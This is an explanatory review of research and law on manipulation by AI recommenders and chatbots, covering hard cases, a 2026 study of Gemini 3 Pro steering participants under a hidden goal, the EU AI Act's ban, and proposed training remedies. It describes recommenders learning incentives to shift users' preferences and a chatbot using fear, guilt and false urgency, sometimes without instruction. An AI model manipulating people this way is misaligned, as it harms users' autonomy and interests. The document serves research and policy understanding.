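Researchers need to choose carefully what they compare a person with when they assess harm. If they compare her with her earlier self and treat every significant change as harmful, they will conclude that a newspaper harms its readers by informing them. They can avoid this by comparing her with how she would have changed anyway, but that baseline is also a problem because people may drift towards extreme views without a recommender.

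### Four hard cases

Suppose a maths tutoring program reorders a student's exercises so that she learns faster. It gets its reward by changing what she believes, and would be useless otherwise. Carroll and colleagues use this case against proposals to treat all intentional influence as manipulation. The student may not know how the program chooses exercises, so it could have the incentive and intent to influence her, and do so covertly. Only the absence of harm would then keep it from counting as manipulation. Her permission seems to explain better why the tutor is acceptable, because she signed up to learn maths. That explanation fits less well for a child whose school chose the program.

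The choice of definition matters most for an addictive feed. Suppose a company openly says that it designed its video feed to be hard to put down. A user reads this, keeps watching for three hours a night and wishes she didn't. If manipulation must be covert, the feed does not manipulate her, even if it harms her greatly. On Ashton and Franklin's account, it may manipulate her unless she has given permission. It is unclear whether she has, because her behaviour suggests permission but her meta-preference suggests otherwise.

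An organ-donor form that registers people unless they opt out greatly increases the number of donors, because changing a default takes effort. Carroll and colleagues note that some people would call this a beneficial manipulation, while others would say that bypassing a person's deliberation is a harm in itself. It is also unclear whether the form changes a preference, since someone who keeps the default may have no view on organ donation before or after.

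Franklin and colleagues cite two standards that lead to different conclusions. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein considers an influence manipulative if it does not engage people's capacity for reflective choice, so a default that works through inertia seems manipulative by his standard. Libertarian paternalists accept influence that helps people pursue their own goals without coercion. They could defend the default for someone who always meant to register, but less easily for someone who objects to donation and didn't notice the box.

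Learning systems sometimes try actions at random to discover their effects. Suppose one such trial shows a betting advert to a recovering gambler, who clicks it and relapses. The system had an incentive to get the click, he did not know why he saw the advert, and it harmed him. Carroll and colleagues think a definition that counted this as manipulation would be too broad, because the system has no consistent tendency to behave this way. Ashton and Franklin's word "deliberate" also excludes it. Carroll and colleagues stress that designers are still responsible for their systems' safety. If the system learns from his click and keeps showing him betting adverts, the case for calling it manipulation becomes much stronger.

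### A test of a language model

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tried to measure manipulation by a chatbot. They define manipulation as a harmful form of persuasion that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. They build on a 2024 taxonomy whose authors included Franklin and Susser. Under this definition, the process of manipulating people always harms them, even if the attempt fails. If it succeeds, the outcome may harm them too.

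The researchers ran nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, covering public policy, finance and health. About two-thirds of the participants talked to the model Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one option. For half of these conversations the researchers told the model to use particular manipulative techniques. For the rest they gave it the same kind of goal but told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. The remaining participants read one-sided information cards.

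All participants rated their view from 0 to 100 before and after. They could then act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus payment. At the end, the researchers explained that the petitions, investment funds and food supplements were all part of the experiment.

To measure the process, the researchers used another language model to check the public policy conversations for eight techniques, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. At least one technique appeared in 30.3% of replies when the researchers had told the tested model to manipulate, and in 8.8% when they had given it only the goal.

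More manipulation did not reliably produce more influence:

- On public policy, both versions of the chatbot had more effect than the cards on several measures, with no significant difference between the two versions.
- In finance, telling the model to manipulate made it better at strengthening views that people already leaned towards, but no better at reversing views.
- In health, the version without manipulative instructions strengthened people's views less often than the cards did.

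Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in people's beliefs, but these correlations do not show that the appeals backfired. Results varied by country, with India differing significantly from Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons.

The 8.8% figure is good evidence that a model with a persuasive goal will sometimes use manipulative techniques without being told to. The results on beliefs are weaker evidence of manipulation, because they include people who changed their minds after hearing a good argument, as Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge. More than nine in ten replies from the model without manipulative instructions contained none of the eight techniques, so ordinary persuasion may explain much of its effect.

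The study does not test two of Ashton and Franklin's concerns. The researchers gave the model its goal, so the results cannot show whether training would give a model an incentive to change people. Their measures of influence also do not distinguish changes that participants welcomed from changes they would have refused.

### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's draft AI Act tried to define manipulation in law. It would have banned systems that used subliminal techniques to distort someone's behaviour in a way that caused physical or psychological harm. According to *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), the wording required intent, because the system had to use these techniques "in order to" distort behaviour.

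Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Missing Mechanisms of Manipulation in the EU AI Act*, proposed broader ideas of manipulation, vulnerability and harm. *The EU’s AI Act needs to address critical manipulation methods*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, makes a similar case for general readers. It cites a meta-analysis that found a small and statistically insignificant effect from subliminal stimuli. If that is right, the draft Act focused on a technique that has little effect and neglected the personalised feeds people use every day.

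Franklin, Tomei and Gorman added that the Act should protect preferences as well as behaviour. Otherwise a system could change someone's preferences now and affect her behaviour only much later, when the connection would be hard to trace.

The European Parliament's amendments dealt with some of these criticisms, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains. In February 2025, the European Commission published its interpretation of the adopted text in *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*.

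| Criticism of the draft | The adopted Act and the guidelines |
|---|---|
| It covered only subliminal techniques | The Act adds "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" |
| It required intent | An effect on behaviour is enough |
| It did not protect people with exploitable psychological traits | The Act protects people who are vulnerable because of age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, but does not mention psychological traits |
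| It ignored harm to people's time and autonomy | The guidelines list physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, which must be significant |
| It protected behaviour and not preferences | The Act still refers to behaviour, though the guidelines also mention the formation of opinions and beliefs |

Parliament's 2023 version had included "known or predicted personality traits" among the vulnerabilities, but the adopted text does not.

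The guidelines take a position on several disputes about definition. They apply the ban to systems that learn to manipulate without any human intending it, and cite Carroll and colleagues on how this can happen through training data. The ban does not apply to "merely incidental" manipulation if the provider has taken appropriate precautions. This exception would probably cover the gambler's advert if it was a single accident, but not if the system went on to target him.

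On secrecy, the law is closer to Ashton and Franklin than to Carroll and colleagues. The ban can apply even when people know about an attempt to influence them, if they cannot control or resist its effect. Under the guidelines, "subliminal" also covers cases where a person does not know how an influence works or what it does to her decisions. *What Is a Subliminal Technique?* (Bermúdez, Nyrup and colleagues, 2023) proposed a similar definition, and Franklin, Tomei and Gorman had recommended that definition for the Act.

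The requirement of significant harm makes the ban much narrower than any of the researchers' definitions. The ban applies to a manipulative technique only if it appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. An addictive feed could meet these conditions. The guidelines give the example of a children's game that uses personalised, unpredictable rewards to encourage compulsive play. A feed that made its users slightly more partisan probably would not meet them, and neither would a chatbot that tried to manipulate people and failed. The European Commission says authorities should interpret the bans narrowly because violating them carries the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

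According to the German regulator's page *Prohibited practices*, the ban has applied since 2 February 2025 and the guidelines are not binding. The Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026, as EUbusiness reported in *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026).

The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments in 2026, delayed some of the Act's other requirements. It also widened restrictions on intimate deepfakes and AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* (2026). The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026) describes the law's main provisions as unchanged.

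The EU may also act against particular designs. In November, Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026) reported on plans to blacklist ten manipulative features. Depending on how the blacklist is worded, regulators might then be able to act against a listed feature without having to prove significant harm.

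## Proposed remedies and the objections to them

Most of the technical remedies try to remove a system's incentive to change its users. Krueger and colleagues point out that a recommender without this incentive may still change someone's tastes by accident. But a recommender rewarded for keeping tastes fixed would resist even changes that come from good arguments or new evidence. They think removing the incentive is often the better choice.

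### Rotating the learners

Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping for training methods that run many learners in parallel. Each learner starts in its own copy of the environment and moves to the next copy at every step. With 20 learners, each one returns to the same copy only after 20 steps.

In their game, a learner can give up half a point now to make the next round worth one point more. When learners are swapped between rounds, a different learner collects that point. The learner that gave up the half point scores worse than its successor, so population-based training, which copies high scorers, no longer favours giving it up.

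Swapping reduced the sacrifice almost to its level under ordinary training. It also worked in a second test, where a deliberately bad guess about one number made another number easier to predict later. But in the game, when there were ten learners and copying happened after every step, the learners still made the sacrifice up to 20% of the time.

Context swapping did not work in the simulated news site. It would also be hard to use on a real platform, because it assumes that the copies do not affect one another. The copies would presumably be separate groups of users, and users share posts across groups. It does not suit a company that wants its recommender to maximise engagement over months either, because swapping is meant to stop learners from benefiting from later effects.

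### Scoring clicks by the original user

Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the recommender for predicted clicks instead of actual ones. The predictions would come from a separate model of what the user liked before the recommender influenced her. In their influence diagram, no path then runs from the posts through her changed opinions to the reward, so the instrumental control incentive disappears. The recommender is still rewarded for showing her posts she would have liked.

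In the earlier click example, polarising the user first earns 21.5 actual clicks over 30 items, while showing only ordinary items earns 15. Under the new score, five polarising items followed by 25 ordinary ones earn 1.5 + 12.5 = 14 predicted clicks, one fewer than the 15 for showing only ordinary items.

This works only if the model predicts what the original user would do. Everitt and colleagues warn against letting the effects of earlier posts into the predictions, and suggest predicting how many clicks each post would get if the user saw it on its own. But other variables can stand in for her opinions. If her changed opinions affect whom she follows, and the model uses the accounts she currently follows, those opinions influence the score again.

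A system can also change something it has no incentive to change, if that thing is statistically related to the system's score. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) credits Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman with showing this. For instance, if the posts that suit a user's original tastes also tend to make her angry, a recommender that serves those tastes will make her angrier.

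### Ignoring effects through a delicate state

Farquhar and colleagues offer a more general version of the same idea. They call part of a system's environment *delicate* if it is hard to specify a reward for it and easy to cause harm by deliberately influencing it. A person's political beliefs are an example, since it may be unethical for a company to rank the beliefs its users could hold.

Their *path-specific objective* scores an action by the reward it would bring if the delicate part developed as it would have under some default action. The system chooses the action *a* that maximises the expected value of

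U(a, Z_default)

where U is the total reward and Z_default is the course the delicate part would take under the default. They prove that a system trained this way has no instrumental control incentive on the delicate part.

Unlike a model of the original user, this comparison can change over time. If someone would have become more interested in politics before an election anyway, the system can respond to her new interest, but it gets no credit for interest it created.

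The system may still change her beliefs as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues therefore also require the delicate part to be *stable*, so that accidental influence is unlikely to do harm. They compare this to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure in the right places but survives use as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, but say proving stability is an open problem. The experiment on X's feed gives some reason to doubt that political beliefs are stable, since a commercial ranking changed some political opinions, perhaps without any incentive to do so.

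The objective is also hard to implement because it requires an estimate of what the user's beliefs would have been under a different action. Experiments generally cannot provide this estimate for effects that take more than one step. Developers would have to rely on assumptions about how users change, and any mistakes in those assumptions would become part of the objective.

### Penalising shifts that are not "natural"

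In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) use a four-step method to try to predict a recommender's effects before a platform releases it.

1. Train a model on records of what users saw and chose, so that it can estimate their tastes and predict their next choices.
2. Use the model to simulate how those tastes would develop under the new recommender.
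3. Compare the result with changes that the designers consider safe.
4. Retrain the recommender with a score that penalises departures from the safe changes.

They represent tastes and items as lists of numbers and measure engagement as u·x, which is high when an item x matches the tastes u. At each step t, the recommender tries to maximise the expected value of

uₜ·xₜ + ν₁(u₀·xₜ) + ν₂(uʳₜ·xₜ)

Here xₜ is the item the user picks, uₜ her current tastes, u₀ her initial tastes, and uʳₜ the tastes she would have had by then if her recommendations had been random. The weights ν₁ and ν₂ determine how much the two comparisons matter, and the experiments gave all three terms equal weight.

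| Tastes used to score the simulated users' choices | Long-run training without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Current tastes (engagement) | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial tastes | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Tastes under random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Total | 6.33 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, users ended up choosing items that were worth nothing by their initial tastes. The penalised system's higher total is less impressive because the system was trained to maximise it. Engagement fell by almost 30% with the penalty. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but it probably would not be slight for a platform that sells advertising.

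These figures come from training with full knowledge of how the simulated users change. When the researchers trained the recommender on their estimated model instead, it still scored a total of 15.52 with the simulated users, compared with 3.36 for an unpenalised recommender trained the same way. This is good evidence that the method can work from behavioural records if the designers know roughly how tastes lead to choices, but it is little evidence of how real tastes change. The researchers also designed the simulation to reward manipulation, by making users with certain tastes more predictable.

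The main dispute is about which tastes count as natural. Ideally, Carroll and colleagues would use the tastes a person would develop if she could see and take in everything available. Since nobody can do that, they use random recommendations as an approximation. Ashton and Franklin find the reasoning promising but this definition unsatisfactory.

The objection is reasonable, because a random feed also influences people. If half of a platform's videos are celebrity gossip, half of a random feed will be too. In the simulation, random recommendations moved users' tastes in roughly the opposite direction from the trained recommenders. Carroll and colleagues accept that their list of safe changes is incomplete and that the penalty will sometimes apply to harmless changes.

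### Asking before changing someone

Ashton and Franklin object more generally that the proposals by Everitt, Farquhar, Carroll and their colleagues don't account for whether the user wants to change. They write that "causal analysis alone won't cut it" because a recommender may cause a change that the user welcomes, and only her meta-preferences can distinguish it from one she would reject.

The objection is strongest against penalties. One of the authors dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them. A food app trained with a penalty would lose points for helping him to like them, unless random meals would have had the same effect. The other methods allow welcome changes as side effects, but they give the system no reason to help him make one.

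Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender that could predict how an item would change a user could ask the user's permission before showing it. They base this on film classification, which warns people about a film's content before they watch it. They also suggest that the system show users the preferences it has inferred. If it has inferred a taste for 1970s musicals, the user could correct it, and the system could treat those viewings as an anomaly.

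The comparison with films has limits. A classifier can watch a film and report that it is violent, whereas a recommender would have to predict the film's effect on a particular person. The user model from 2022 makes such predictions, but only for simulated people. Tastes may also change gradually. One more cooking video might make no noticeable difference even if a hundred did, so there may be no obvious moment to ask for permission. A platform could instead ask to steer the whole feed in some direction, but the user would then be agreeing to something much vaguer.

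Ashton and Franklin also acknowledge that a recommender could change a user's meta-preferences first. The user would then sincerely agree to a change she would once have refused. They don't know how easy this would be.

### Which preferences should count

Even if a system could predict exactly how a person would change, it would still need to know which of her preferences to serve. Carroll, Foote and colleagues examine this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). One co-author is Stuart Russell, whose book *Human Compatible* Ashton and Franklin cite.

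Standard models of decision-making give a person one fixed reward function, but Carroll and colleagues use several, one for each "cognitive state", and let the system's actions change which state the person is in. In their main example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories but would become a conspiracy theorist if he saw them. The first conspiracy video scores −100 because he still dislikes them, and each later one scores +100. From the third video onward, a system that adds up his reactions does better by converting him.

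They prove a more general result for a simplified case with two reward functions, where one action switches the person permanently from the first to the second. Let r₁ be the highest average reward per step that the system can earn without switching her, and r₂ an average it can earn afterwards. If

r₂ − r₁ > ε

for some positive margin ε, then over a long enough period every optimal policy changes her. The cost of the switch is limited, while the gain continues at every step. The earlier click example follows the same logic. Polarising the user costs one click at first and then gains 0.3 clicks per item.

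Planning over a shorter period can remove this incentive but may create others. Clickbait gets clicks now but makes users trust the recommendations less later, so only a system that looks ahead has a reason to avoid it. This was one reason YouTube explored longer planning periods.

Carroll and colleagues then compare eight objectives, several of which resemble the remedies above.

| Objective | Preferences used to judge the system | Main problem |
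|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at each moment | Rewards making her easier to please |
| Final reward | Those she has at the end | Ignores her earlier objections |
| Initial reward | Those she had at the start | Can lock in old preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had without the system | Gives up on helping her improve on that course |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those she has at each moment, provided the system has not altered their course | Often permits only inaction |
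| Myopic reward | Those she has now, for the next step only | Can still favour clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One set chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every set she could come to have | Often permits only inaction |

Carroll and colleagues propose ParetoUD, which accepts a policy only if it scores at least as well as doing nothing under every reward function the person might have. Among the policies that pass, it picks one that no other policy can beat under one reward function without doing worse under another. In Bob's case, only inaction passes. Carroll and colleagues suggest that when a system has no clearly beneficial action available, its designers should consider whether to build it at all.

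Their analysis also weakens the case for using the original user's preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, but would hate the life if he had it. Serving his initial preferences would lead a system to change him, by encouraging him to become a poet and keeping him at it even once he was miserable.

Carroll and colleagues' work gives Ashton and Franklin's objection some formal support. They note that a different story with the same mathematical structure can make the system's influence seem desirable. If the conspiracy videos were piano lessons that Bob disliked at first and later loved, many people would approve. No one can tell from the numbers alone which kind of case it is. Carroll and colleagues' model also cannot directly express preferences about such changes, so they suggest extending it to let a person evaluate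 a move from one reward function to another.

### A limit on influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing. They accept that AI systems will influence preferences and propose to limit how much. Their measure of influence at time t is

Δₜ = d(average preferences under the system, average preferences under a baseline)

where d is a measure of distance. The sum of Δₜ over the whole period must not exceed a budget B, and no single Δₜ may exceed a maximum δ. The baseline depends on the setting. For many systems it might be minimal intervention, but for a teaching program it might be a human tutor.

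This allows some beneficial influence, which is an advantage over ParetoUD, but the formula has odd consequences. Kanwal and Tran intend the limit δ to control how fast people change, yet Δₜ measures distance from the baseline rather than change since the previous step, so the formula allows a sudden jump to just below the limit. A lasting change also uses up the budget at every step, so a hobby that someone enjoys for years could use more of it than a harmful obsession that lasts a week. And because the formula compares averages, a system equally likely to push someone to the far left or the far right might appear to have no effect.

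Designers could probably fix these problems with a different measure. Choosing a baseline is harder. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that comparing against no intervention works badly for someone who already has an addiction, because helping her would count as influence. They leave the baseline, the distance measure and both limits open.

The limit on influence is one of five constraints. Another forbids the system from increasing factual errors that shape what people want. A third tests whether the person endorses the outcome according to her final preferences. Used alone, this test would have the same weakness as the final-reward objective. Kanwal and Tran call these constraints meta-preferences, a term they take from Franklin and colleagues. But Ashton and Franklin want to learn meta-preferences from each user, while in Kanwal and Tran's proposal the designers would choose much of the content.

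### Control, explanation and real users

Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, is closer to Ashton and Franklin. He argues that recommenders should ask users what they want to see and explain their suggestions. Someone who watches a video for twelve seconds may have enjoyed it, hated it or looked away, and watch time alone cannot show which.

Brown also gives a reason not to rely entirely on consent. The BBC journalist Ellie House realised that she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify kept recommending programmes and music with lesbian or bisexual themes. This might not have happened if the services had shown her only what she asked for, because people cannot easily request a change they do not yet know they would welcome. Brown suggests that a recommender could tell users which groups they resemble and ask whether they want more of what those groups like.

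Explanations matter because users can misread their recommendations. In one of Brown's hypothetical cases, a progressive Muslim woman is shown conservative religious posts because of the neighbourhood she lives in, but concludes that she must behave like a conservative. But developers still lack good ways to explain the most complex recommenders, and many users ignore the controls they already have. Brown replies that the evidence that users ignore controls concerns simple ones such as "See fewer posts like this", and that people might use a recommender more if they could talk to it.

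None of these papers tests its remedy on real users. Krueger and colleagues used simulations, as did the 2022 study of penalties, and the later proposals rest on theory or invented examples. Simulations have the advantage that researchers can check estimates of a simulated user's preferences against the true ones, which they can never observe directly in a real person.

The closest evidence from real people is a phone-use experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, published in 2022 and described by Brown. Participants could set screen-time limits that they could not easily override. Without being paid to do so, 78% set binding limits and kept using them into the final weeks. Screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. This supports the idea that many people have preferences about their own habits and will act on them if they have a practical way to do so. It does not show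 that they could judge a gradual change in their tastes or opinions.

A platform has little reason to offer such tools if they reduce engagement. Carroll and colleagues similarly warn in the 2024 paper that commercial pressure will often conflict with users' well-being. One way round this is "middleware", an outside service that users would choose to rank their feeds, so the company that profits from their attention would no longer decide alone what they see. Brown discusses the idea, and the political scientist Francis Fukuyama has defended it.
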